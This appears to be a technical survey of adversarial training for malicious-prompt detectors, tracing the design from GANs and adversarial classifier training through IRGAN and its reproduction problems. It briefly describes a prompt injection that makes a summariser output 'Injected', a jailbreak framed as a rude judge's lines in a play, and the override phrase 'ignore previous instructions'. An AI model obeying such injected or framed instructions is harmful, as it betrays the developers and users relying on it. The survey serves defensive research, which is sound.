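# Generator-defender adversarial training after IRGAN for detecting malicious prompts

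## Malicious prompts, detectors and two-player training

Generator-defender adversarial training builds a detector for malicious prompts by training it against an attack generator. The generator produces malicious inputs, and the detector learns to flag them while letting ordinary inputs through. As either one improves, it gives the other new material to learn from. The design draws on two lines of machine-learning research from the 2010s, generative adversarial networks and the adversarial training of classifiers. IRGAN, a 2017 method for training search engines, was an early attempt to apply this kind of two-player game to text documents. No prompt detector is known to have been based on IRGAN, but the structures are similar enough to compare.

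### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and where a detector sits

A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it. Developers build applications by adding data from elsewhere to their own instruction, and a prompt injection attack puts a competing instruction in that data. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bot instructed to summarise a passage concisely. The passage is the American Declaration of Independence, to which somebody has added a line telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output the word "Injected." The bot outputs "Injected" instead of a summary.

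In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they don't distinguish instructions from data. A database engine can keep the two separate, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

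In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who adds wording that leads the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to insult people. A user who asks for an insult gets a refusal, but a user who asks for the lines of a rude judge in a play about a baking contest may get one anyway. Jacob and colleagues point out that a prompt injection can ask for something the model would normally produce, such as the word "Injected", and that a jailbreak doesn't have to override an application's instructions. They list confusion between the two attacks among the likely causes of false alarms in earlier detectors.

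Detectors are most often placed in front of the model. In this arrangement, described in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the detector reads one input, blocks it or forwards it unchanged, and has no access to what the model does next. Either the application's developer or the model's provider can run it. Detection is harder for the provider because its traffic includes ordinary chat, which almost never contains an injection and should not be blocked.

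When a model works as an agent, calling tools such as email search or a calendar, the detector can screen each tool's output before the model reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies this set-up. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) instead trains classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) scores the record of an agent's session after it has finished, which can identify a hijacking but is too late to prevent it.

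### What a false alarm costs

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs it flags as malicious, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious inputs it passes as benign. Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input counts as malicious. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR but raises the FNR, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

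Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them, 100, are malicious. A detector with an FNR of 5% catches 95. With an FPR of 2%, which sounds respectable, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 benign inputs. That makes 293 alarms, of which about a third are right. Abbasi and colleagues give the general formula for this share, the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi \,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

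where π is the proportion of inputs that are malicious. When π is small, the FPR dominates. Cutting it to 0.1% in the example leaves about 10 false alarms, and roughly nine alarms in ten are then right. Perfecting the detection of attacks instead, with the FPR still at 2%, would add five true alarms and hardly move the ratio.

One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would rank a random attacked session above a random unattacked one about 88% of the time, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Jacob and colleagues held detectors to a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, their own detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4%.

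False alarms also compound, because an agent may read several tool outputs during a task and a single wrong flag can stop the whole task. Liu found that a detector called PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs on the AgentDojo benchmark, enough to block 59.8% of the tasks. One of the flagged outputs was a message confirming a password update. Detectors also struggle with benign inputs that merely discuss security. Shire and Kim report a detector that did almost perfectly on held-out test data but still blocked about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. They built that set to provoke mistakes, so the figure does not estimate the false-alarm rate on everyday traffic. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, conclude that applications may stop using a detector with a high FPR.

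### Why a fixed list of attacks falls short

The obvious way to build a detector is to train a classifier to separate known attacks from ordinary text, but attackers can write new attacks. David C warns against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" because there are endless ways to say the same thing. A trained classifier generalises further than a phrase list, but measurements of how much further are discouraging.

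Fomin assembled 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts and compared the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, with one where the detector is trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a model, accuracy was 99.5% in the first test and 79.4% in the second. Part of the gap arises because many datasets are wholly malicious or wholly benign, so a classifier can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

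Liu reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs.

These results motivate generating attacks during training. If a list of known attacks is always out of date, a second model or a search procedure can keep extending it, targeting whatever the detector currently misses. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* that defensive instructions written against a fixed set of jailbreaks cover new ones poorly, and that an iterated game widens the coverage.

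The evidence supports that argument only in part. Neither Fomin nor Liu tested adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, so their figures measure how much performance drops on unfamiliar data, not against a determined opponent. Liu also found that familiarity with an attack's wording did not improve detection. PIGuard had seen 53 of the 62 attack strings from another benchmark, but only as short free-standing prompts. When Liu placed the strings inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had seen and 55.8% of those it had not. The best detector on both agent benchmarks shared no data with either and had trained on inputs structured like an agent's. A generator that only rewords its attacks could therefore produce thousands of new examples without helping a detector catch attacks inside tool outputs.

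### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the best-known two-player design in machine learning, the generative adversarial network (GAN), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Their goal was to generate realistic samples, such as images of handwritten digits, and was unrelated to security. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data and not from the generator. The paper compares G to counterfeiters and D to police.

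Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated samples a probability near 0. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that such games are also called "minimax" games because they involve an outer minimisation and an inner maximisation.

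Suppose the generator holds still. Write p_data(x) for how often a sample x turns up in the real data and p_gen(x) for how often the generator produces it. At that x the discriminator is choosing a number D to maximise p_data log D + p_gen log(1 − D), and a line of calculus gives the answer:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The best discriminator gives 0.75 to a sample that is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. With this discriminator substituted into the objective, the generator minimizes −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best by copying the real distribution exactly. The formula then gives 1/2 for every sample, and the discriminator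 can do no better than guess at random. This is the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

The proof that training reaches this point assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step. In practice, training alternates between k updates to the discriminator and one to the generator, with k = 1 in the original experiments. Early on, the discriminator can reject the generator's crude output so confidently that the generator gets almost no gradient, which it needs to determine how to adjust its parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but gives a stronger gradient early in training. They also warned that a generator trained too long without updates to the discriminator can map many different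 noise inputs to the same output, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario" and now usually known as mode collapse.

Designers usually train a GAN for its generator, and at equilibrium the discriminator can no longer tell generated samples from real ones. Developers of a prompt detector want the discriminator instead, and it must keep identifying attacks correctly however natural their wording becomes.

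### Adversarial training of classifiers

A second two-player design does keep the classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the discovery that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a network misclassify it. They proposed training on the worst such changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

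Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss, which measures the classifier's error. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximisation searches S for the change δ that increases the loss most. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then moves the image back into the permitted range if the step took it outside. The outer minimisation trains the classifier on the altered image with its original label. The attacker is a search procedure run afresh on each example. It has no parameters to learn, so training produces only a classifier.

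The method worked within limits. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a simple one-step attack cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack on the network itself. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, the adversarially trained network was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under attack.

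When Mądry and colleagues trained a network only against large one-step changes, it learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to the multi-step search. When they trained a very small network against the strong attack, it predicted the same class for every input. Training a detector against a weak generator can thus give false confidence, while a strong generator can prevent a weak detector from learning.

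Applying this to prompts raises a difficulty with S. A digit 7 with slightly altered pixels is still a 7, so the original label stays correct, but changing a few words can turn an attack into a harmless sentence. Training the detector to flag that sentence teaches it to raise false alarms. Prompt games therefore need a validity check that a generated text is still a working or realistic attack. Liu and colleagues point out that an altered image makes a classifier do its own task badly, whereas an injection usually makes the model do a different task, which helps the defender because a detector can look for that switch.

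### Why text needs a policy gradient

Text also causes problems for the generator. In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes back through the generated image and shows how to change each pixel slightly, for example by making it a shade lighter. The generator adjusts its parameters accordingly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) observe in *SeqGAN* that such small changes make little sense for words, since the vocabulary probably has no token that corresponds to a slight change in "please". Choosing one token from a list is a discrete step, so the gradient cannot pass back through it. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) avoids this problem by replacing the discrete choice with a continuous approximation during training.

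Yu and colleagues use a policy gradient, which treats writing as a series of decisions. The generator samples a complete text, the discriminator scores it, and the score serves as a reward. Training then raises the probability of the choices that led to high rewards. For one sampled text y of T tokens, the estimated direction of improvement is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} Q_t \; \nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

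where G_θ(y_t | …) is the probability the generator gave to the token it chose at step t, and Q_t is the reward expected after that choice. Say the generator is equally likely to open with "please" or "kindly", and texts with the second opening score 0.8 on average against 0.2 for the first. Over many samples the updates shift probability towards "kindly", although no gradient ever passed through the discriminator.

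Rewards arrive only at the end of a text, so Yu and colleagues estimate Q_t for an unfinished text by having the generator complete it several times and averaging the scores. This takes extra computation and the estimate is still noisy, but the method works with any numerical reward, even one that isn't differentiable. The reward can therefore come from a detector's verdict or from a check on whether the target model followed the injected instruction.

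## 2017: IRGAN's game between a document selector and a relevance judge

A search engine ranks documents by how well they answer a query. *IRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) trained two ranking models against each other, using the same kind of policy gradient as SeqGAN. One model, like a GAN's generator, selects documents that look relevant to a query, and the other, like the discriminator, judges whether a given document is relevant. "IR" stands for information retrieval.

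### Two kinds of retrieval model and too few labels

By 2017, researchers in information retrieval had two kinds of model. A generative model takes a query and gives each document in the collection a probability of being one the user wants. A discriminative model takes a query and a document and predicts how relevant the document is. Jain and Kamath (2019), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Improved Convergence in IRGAN*, write these as q → d and q + d → r, where q is the query, d the document and r a relevance score.

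Both kinds need labelled examples, which are scarce. In the web search data that Wang and colleagues used, each query had about five documents marked relevant and about 1,000 that they treated as unlabelled, some of which may also be relevant. The shortage is worse when the labels come from behaviour such as clicks, because a user who didn't click on a document may never have seen it.

A discriminative model also needs examples of irrelevant documents, called negatives. Documents drawn at random make poor negatives because most have nothing to do with the query, and the model soon rejects them easily. It learns more from "hard negatives", which look relevant but aren't.

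Wang and colleagues wanted each model to supply what the other lacked. The generative model searches the unlabelled documents for ones that are hard for the discriminative model to reject, and the discriminative model's scores guide the generative model towards those that most resemble the labelled documents.

### The pointwise objective

In the pointwise version of IRGAN, the discriminator judges one document at a time. Both players train on the same quantity:

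$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p_{\text{true}}(d \mid q_n, r)}[\log D(d \mid q_n)] + \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p_\theta(d \mid q_n, r)}[\log(1 - D(d \mid q_n))] \Big)$$

Here q_n is the nth of N training queries, d is a document and r is the kind of relevance. The distribution p_true describes which documents users find relevant. Nobody knows it in full, so the labelled documents serve as samples from it. The generator, with parameters θ, has the distribution p_θ. The discriminator, with parameters φ, produces D(d | q_n), an estimate of the probability that d came from p_true and not from the generator.

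Each player has a scoring function that gives any query and document a number. The discriminator's is f and the generator's is g:

$$D(d \mid q) = \sigma\big(f_\phi(d,q)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad p_\theta(d \mid q, r) = \frac{\exp g_\theta(q,d)}{\sum_j \exp g_\theta(q,d_j)}$$

The function σ maps the discriminator's score to the range from 0 to 1. The generator uses a softmax to turn its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across all candidate documents.

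IRGAN's objective has the same form as a GAN's and, in theory, the same equilibrium. Its generator assigns probabilities to a fixed pool of existing documents and samples from it, whereas a GAN's generator creates new images. A prompt detector built on this plan would replace the relevant documents with benign inputs and the selected documents with attacks.

### The generator's reward

Only the second term of the objective depends on the generator, so the generator's task is to minimise the expected value of log(1 − D). Since 1 − σ(f) equals 1/(1 + exp f), log(1 − D) is the same as −log(1 + exp f). Minimising it means maximising the expected value of

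$$R(d) = \log(1 + \exp f_\phi(d,q))$$

This is the generator's reward for selecting document d. It is close to zero when the discriminator firmly rejects the document and roughly equal to the score f when the discriminator firmly accepts it.

As with SeqGAN's tokens, no gradient can pass back through the choice of a document. The expected reward, however, is just a sum over the M candidates of each one's probability times its reward, and the probabilities do change smoothly with θ. Using the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient becomes an average that the generator can estimate by sampling:

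$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_\theta(d_i \mid q_n, r)\, R(d_i) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim p_\theta}\big[R(d)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d \mid q_n, r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(d_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d_k \mid q_n, r)$$

where d_1 to d_K are documents sampled from the generator. Unlike SeqGAN's generator, IRGAN's makes a single choice and gets its reward at once, which makes the calculation much simpler.

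### One update in numbers

Suppose the pool for a query holds three documents, A, B and C. The generator currently gives A the highest probability, but the discriminator gives C the highest relevance score.

| Document | Generator's probability | Discriminator's D | Reward | Expected change in generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
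| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.30 | +0.29 |

The rewards are −log(1 − D), or equivalently log(1 + exp f). Their mean, weighted by the generator's probabilities, is 0.85. For a softmax, the expected change in a document's score g is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean. For C, that is 0.2 × (2.30 − 0.85) = 0.29. If the generator takes a step of this size, its probabilities move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28.

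Those are averages, and the update from a single sample can move a score in the wrong direction. The generator samples A half the time. A is the worst choice of the three, but its reward of 0.22 is positive, so the update from that sample raises its score by 0.11. The updates from B and C, which are sampled less often, have to outweigh this.

Wang and colleagues used a different reward, 2D − 1, in their experiments. *Evaluating a Generative Adversarial Framework for Information Retrieval* (Deshpande and Khapra, 2020) gives the same formula. With this reward, the three rewards are −0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, and sampling A now lowers A's score by 0.30. The expected changes are −0.26, +0.08 and +0.18, in the same direction as before.

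Wang and colleagues changed the reward to 2D − 1 mainly to keep training stable. The generator could have maximised log D, as in a GAN, but early in training the discriminator often gives the selected documents a D close to zero, which makes log D a large negative number (−6.9 at D = 0.001). In an image GAN, another factor in the gradient limits the effect of this, but in IRGAN the reward multiplies the update directly, so the parameters can explode. The reward 2D − 1 always stays between −1 and 1.

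The discriminator then trains on the selected documents as negatives. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to f is −D, so training lowers a selected document's score in proportion to D, the discriminator's estimate of its relevance. Multiplying D by each document's chance of selection gives expected downward pushes of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18 on A, B and C before the generator's update, and 0.08, 0.20 and 0.26 after it. The generator has thus shifted the discriminator's training towards C, the document with the highest D.

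### The training loop

Both models first learn from the labelled data in a warm-up, then take turns training until performance levels off. In the generator's turn, it samples K documents for each query, the discriminator scores them with its own parameters fixed, and the policy gradient updates the generator. In the discriminator's turn, the generator selects a fresh set of documents as negatives, and the discriminator trains on these and the labelled relevant documents as an ordinary two-class classifier. Each turn lasts for several passes over the training data, according to Jain and Kamath, who found the schedule unstable.

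Wang and colleagues varied the training setup by task. They trained both models from scratch for web search but started from pre-trained models for question answering. For recommendation, they gave the discriminator equal numbers of positives and selected negatives.

A very large pool makes it hard for the generator to learn. If it samples a handful of items from more than 10,000, it may never pick one with a good reward to learn from. Wang and colleagues suggest forcing some known positives into the sample and using importance sampling to reweight the results, which corrects for the bias this introduces. Computation also increases with the size of the pool, because the softmax needs a score for every candidate.

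### What selecting from a pool does to the labels

The discriminator treats every document the generator selects as a negative, and nobody checks whether the document is actually irrelevant. If C in the example is relevant but unlabelled, the discriminator will still learn to give it a lower score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator often selects even documents already labelled relevant, because the pool is finite. An image GAN hardly ever has this problem, since its generator is very unlikely to reproduce a training image exactly.

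IRGAN argues that the game tolerates such mistakes. A hidden relevant document tends to share features with the labelled ones, whose scores the discriminator keeps raising, so its score recovers after each push. The paper compares the documents to bars of soap floating in water. The discriminator kicks down whatever floats up, but the hidden relevant bars are linked to labelled bars that always stay at the surface, so they should settle higher than the irrelevant ones. The analogy comes with no proof and depends on the relevant documents resembling one another.

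When a reworded attack has become harmless but keeps the label "malicious", a prompt detector may have nothing like the links in IRGAN's soap analogy to correct the prompt's score. IRGAN has no validity check to catch such cases.

Selection also has an advantage, because every negative is a genuine document from the same collection as the positives. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that retrieval can suffer without this. Zhang and colleagues trained a retrieval model on hard negatives written by a large language model, instead of picking them from the collection as search engineers now mostly do. On a Chinese search benchmark, the model's NDCG@10 score was 68.82 with picked negatives and 0.00 with written ones. NDCG@10 gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten, and more credit the higher they rank. Mixing picked and written negatives worked slightly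 better than picked negatives alone on that benchmark, but worse on the other three. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, the score fell from 77.15 to 74.33.

Some of the written documents were vague or off topic. But the retrieval model also learned to recognise the language model's style, which let it reject the written negatives without considering relevance. By late in training, the written negatives' weight in the loss had fallen more than a thousandfold, while the picked negatives stayed hard. The same could plausibly happen to a prompt detector, which might learn to flag its generator's style and then miss attacks written by people. The experiment doesn't settle this, because its language model wrote negatives from a fixed instruction and never trained against the retrieval model. Written negatives can work, since a method Zhang and colleagues designed to fix both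 faults raised the score on Natural Questions to 78.17.

A selector can only pick documents already in its pool, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, no search will find a document with a particular flaw if the collection has none. That may be acceptable for search engines, which only have to rank the collection. But attackers can write new prompts, so a pool of known attacks has the same weakness as a fixed training list. In *From Noise to Order*, Ebrahimi, Mitra and colleagues (2026) observe that IRGAN and its successors made more use of the GAN's adversarial side than of its generative side.

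### Judging documents in pairs

In the pairwise version of IRGAN, the discriminator compares two documents for the same query. It estimates the probability that document d_i is more relevant than d_j as σ(f(d_i, q) − f(d_j, q)). With scores of 2.0 and 1.5, for example, that probability is 0.62. The labelled data supply real pairs, in which one document is known to be more relevant than the other. The generator builds its own pairs using documents it selects from the pool, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from the real pairs.

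This suits tasks where the order of the top results matters most. Wang and colleagues used the pairwise version for question answering, where usually only one answer is correct, and the pointwise version for recommendation, where a user may like many items. They tried both on web search.

### Results on three tasks

The web search data came from LETOR 4.0, a benchmark that represents each pair of a query and a web page by 46 numbers, such as how often the query's words occur in the title, how many links lead to the page and how many slashes its address contains (Qin and Liu, 2013, *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets*). The models received only these numbers, not the pages' text. Wang and colleagues used a part of the benchmark with 784 queries, four fifths for training and the rest for testing. They grouped pages that assessors had judged irrelevant with pages nobody had judged, and treated both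 as unlabelled. Both players were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

For recommendation, the query is a user and the documents are films. Wang and colleagues used ratings from Movielens (943 users and 1,683 films) and Netflix (480,189 users and 17,770 films). They counted five-star ratings as positive and treated everything else as unknown. Each player represented users and films as short lists of numbers and scored a film by how well its list matched the user's.

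The question-answering dataset, InsuranceQA, consists of questions from real users with answers by professionals. The system has to find the one right answer among 500 candidates. Each player used a small convolutional network to turn a question and an answer into vectors, and scored the pair by the similarity of those vectors.

| Data | Measure | Best rival method | IRGAN pointwise | IRGAN pairwise |
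|---|---|---|---|---|
| LETOR web search | Precision@5 | 0.1352 (LambdaRank) | 0.1657 | 0.1676 |
| Movielens | Precision@5 | 0.3474 (LambdaFM) | 0.3750 | not tested |
| Netflix | Precision@5 | 0.3790 (LambdaFM) | 0.4335 | not tested |
| InsuranceQA, first test set | Precision@1 | 0.6294 (LambdaCNN) | not tested | 0.6444 |
| InsuranceQA, second test set | Precision@1 | 0.6006 (LambdaCNN) | not tested | 0.6111 |

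Precision@5 is the share of the top five results that are relevant, and Precision@1 is the share of questions whose top-ranked answer is correct. The rival methods each train a single model. LambdaFM and LambdaCNN also look for hard negatives, but they find them using that model's own current scores.

The web search gain is the largest, at 24% for the pairwise version, but it comes from a small test. Precision@5 rises from 0.1352 to 0.1676, which means the top five results contain an average of about 0.84 relevant pages instead of 0.68. Over about 157 test queries, that adds up to roughly 25 more relevant pages. Wang and colleagues found the improvement in Precision@5 statistically significant for both versions, but marked none of the web search improvements in NDCG as significant.

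The recommendation results are stronger, with significant gains on every measure in both datasets. Movielens is small, but Netflix has more than 100 million ratings. The gains in question answering are slight, about 27 more correct answers among the 1,800 questions of the first test set, and Deshpande and Khapra could not reproduce them.

In question answering, about a third of the negative documents that IRGAN's generator selected differed from those that LambdaCNN selected for its own training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a separate generator is worthwhile, but it does not show that the documents that differed were more useful.

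### How narrowly the generator should select

When the discriminator is fixed, the generator's best strategy is to put all its probability on whichever item the discriminator scores highest, as Jin, Lian and colleagues (2020) prove in *Sampling-Decomposable Generative Adversarial Recommender*. The expected reward is a weighted average of the individual rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the three-document example, choosing C every time would earn 2.30, compared with 0.85 for the current mixture.

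A generator that always picked the highest-scoring document would train the discriminator poorly. The discriminator would see only one negative per query, and Jin and colleagues note that the highest-scoring items are also the most likely to be relevant but unlabelled. They add a bonus for spreading probability across the documents. With a bonus weight of 1, the best probabilities in the example become 0.09 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.73 for C, so the generator still picks C most often but sometimes picks A or B.

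Wang and colleagues controlled the spread of the generator's choices by dividing its scores by a sampling temperature τ before applying the softmax. Near zero, the generator always picks its highest-scoring candidate, and at high temperatures it picks almost at random. On web search the best value was 0.2, with worse results on either side, and Movielens showed a similar pattern. If a generator's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01 at 0.2. The best setting therefore strongly favoured the top candidate but still allowed others to be picked. A developer who trains a detector against an attack generator faces a similar trade-off, because a generator that keeps repeating its best attack gives the detector little else to learn from.

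Wang and colleagues also varied the relative capacity of the two players on web search by making each either a linear model or a small neural network. In the pointwise version, the network worked better than the linear model as the generator, but a network discriminator could give poor guidance to a linear generator. In the pairwise version, the network was the better discriminator. They concluded that whichever player makes the final predictions should have at least as much capacity as its opponent. A prompt detector would then need at least as much capacity as the attack generator, which would take a lot of compute when the generator is a large language model. The evidence for this rule is thin because it comes from two very small models on one dataset.

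### Which player to keep

A search company can use either player, since both rank documents. The developer of a prompt detector has to use the discriminator, so it matters which player the game improved.

In the pointwise version the generator improved more, and the recommendation results in the table are the generator's. When Jin and colleagues later tried the pointwise discriminator on recommendation, it did very poorly. They had expected it to outperform the generator, because it learns directly from the labelled data while the generator learns only from the discriminator's scores.

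In the pairwise version, the discriminator did better than the generator. On InsuranceQA, it beat LambdaCNN, while the generator tended to get worse during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator rarely received positive feedback because each question had one right answer and many wrong ones. They left open why the two versions ended so differently. For web search, it is unclear which model produced the pairwise score, because Wang and colleagues name the generator when they present the results but the discriminator when they discuss capacity.

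A pairwise discriminator learns only to order documents, so the pairwise result is less encouraging for security than it sounds. Adding 10 to the score of every document for a query would not change the differences between scores, and so would not change the training objective. A prompt detector usually scores one input at a time and compares the score with a fixed threshold, which is closer to what the pointwise discriminator does.

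A later search system gives better evidence that such a game can improve the judge. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Retriever-Ranker for dense text retrieval*, built both players from pre-trained language models. A fast retriever selects negatives from the collection, and a slower, more accurate ranker has to distinguish the true document from them. An extra term in the retriever's loss keeps its scores close to the ranker's, which prevents it from selecting only a few documents. On Natural Questions, the ranker put a passage containing the answer first for 60.6% of questions before adversarial training and 64.2% after, with the same retriever supplying the candidates both times.

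## 2017 to 2020: Why IRGAN and other text games trained badly

IRGAN's game has an equilibrium in theory, but Wang and colleagues said that reaching it in practice was an open problem. Their learning curves suggest that the two models often don't reach it. On web search, the better model's results levelled off after about 150 passes through the training data in the pointwise version and about 60 in the pairwise version. On Movielens the curves were less steady, and Wang and colleagues suggest using a validation set to decide when to stop training early. On question answering, the pre-trained generator got worse as adversarial training continued.

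A bad generator can spoil the discriminator's training, because the discriminator learns from the documents that the generator selects. A failing generator can therefore be a problem even for a developer who only wants the discriminator. Deshpande and Khapra made this argument in 2020 and also asked whether IRGAN needed a generator at all.

### The constant baseline

A policy gradient points the right way on average, but single updates are noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a number b, called the baseline, from every reward:

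$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim p_\theta}\big[(R(d) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d \mid q)\big]$$

Subtracting b from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term is b times the sum of p ∇log p over all documents. That sum is the gradient of the total probability, and it is zero because the total is always 1. The subtraction does change the spread of the updates, which is small when b is close to the average reward for the query. The updates then raise the probability of documents with above-average rewards and lower the probability of the rest.

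Wang and colleagues include this average in their derivation, but computing it means scoring every document, and their implementation uses a constant baseline of 0.5 instead. The reward is 2(D − 0.5), or 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's estimate.

That constant suits a query for which D averages about 0.5. Suppose instead that the discriminator firmly rejects all three documents in the earlier example, with D = 0.01 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.03 for C, while the generator's probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. C is the best choice, and the expected change in its score is +0.005. But C's reward is −0.94, so whenever the generator samples C, the update lowers C's score by 0.75. Updates from sampling A and B raise C's score, and these much larger changes nearly cancel, leaving the small expected increase. With the query's own average D, 0.017, as the baseline, sampling C raises its score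 by 0.02, and the expected change is still +0.005.

Deshpande and Khapra derive a lower bound on the variance of the updates:

$$\text{Var} \ge (b - R_{\max})^2 \, C$$

Here R_max is the highest reward among the documents that score below the baseline, and C does not depend on b. The derivation assumes that the generator almost always picks such documents early in training. With b at 0.5, the first factor is 0.04 if R_max is 0.3, and 0.16 if R_max is 0.1. R_max should be lower when relevant documents are rare, because fooling the discriminator is then harder. Relevant documents make up about 0.2% of the candidates in question answering, 0.5% in web search and 1.5% in recommendation, so the bound is higher for the first two tasks.

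A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee higher variance, but the prediction fits the curves that Deshpande and Khapra cite, in which the generator got worse on question answering and on the pairwise version of web search. It fits the pointwise version less well, because relevant documents were just as rare there, yet the generator improved enough to produce the published results. The constant baseline is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rerunning IRGAN with a better baseline would have tested the explanation directly, but the paper reports no such run.

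### Training without a generator

Deshpande and Khapra then built two systems with no generator. Single-D is one discriminator that supplies its own negatives. It scores the documents for a query and draws each one as a negative with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of the scores. Dual-D has two discriminators that draw negatives for each other, and the evaluation uses one of them, chosen at random. Both systems use the labelled documents as positives, as IRGAN does.

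| Model | Web search, Precision@5 | Movielens, Precision@5 | InsuranceQA, Precision@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.1352 (LambdaRank) | 0.3474 (LambdaFM) | 0.629 (LambdaCNN) |
| IRGAN pointwise | 0.1657 | 0.3750 | not tested |
| IRGAN pairwise | 0.1676 | not tested | 0.616 |
| Single-D | 0.1676 | 0.3675 | 0.614 |
| Dual-D | 0.1733 | 0.3450 | 0.623 |

On web search, Single-D matched the better version of IRGAN, and Dual-D did slightly better. Dual-D's gain is weak evidence by itself. It amounts to four or five more relevant pages in the top five results across about 157 test queries, and Deshpande and Khapra chose each model's random seed along with its other settings. The tie matters more because Single-D, a single model with no opponent, did as well as IRGAN's two-player game.

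IRGAN scored highest on recommendation. Deshpande and Khapra call its lead over Single-D negligible, with Single-D making seven more mistakes for 943 users. That figure seems to count one recommendation per user, but precision@5 covers five, so the gap is closer to 35 films out of 4,715. Dual-D scored below both Single-D and LambdaFM.

Deshpande and Khapra could not reproduce IRGAN's published question-answering score of 0.6444, even with the original random seeds from its developers. Their runs scored 0.616, equivalent to about 50 fewer correct answers on a test set of 1,800 questions. Dual-D answered about 13 more questions correctly than those runs. Both scored below the 0.629 published for LambdaCNN, but that score comes from the 2017 experiments and may not be comparable.

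Deshpande and Khapra conclude that IRGAN's generator does harm. As it gets worse, the negatives it selects look less like relevant documents, so the discriminator can reject them easily and learns little. IRGAN with a failing generator amounts to a poor form of noise-contrastive estimation, a method that trains a model to tell real data from noise and works best when the noise resembles the data. Single-D and Dual-D improve during training, so the negatives they select get harder to reject.

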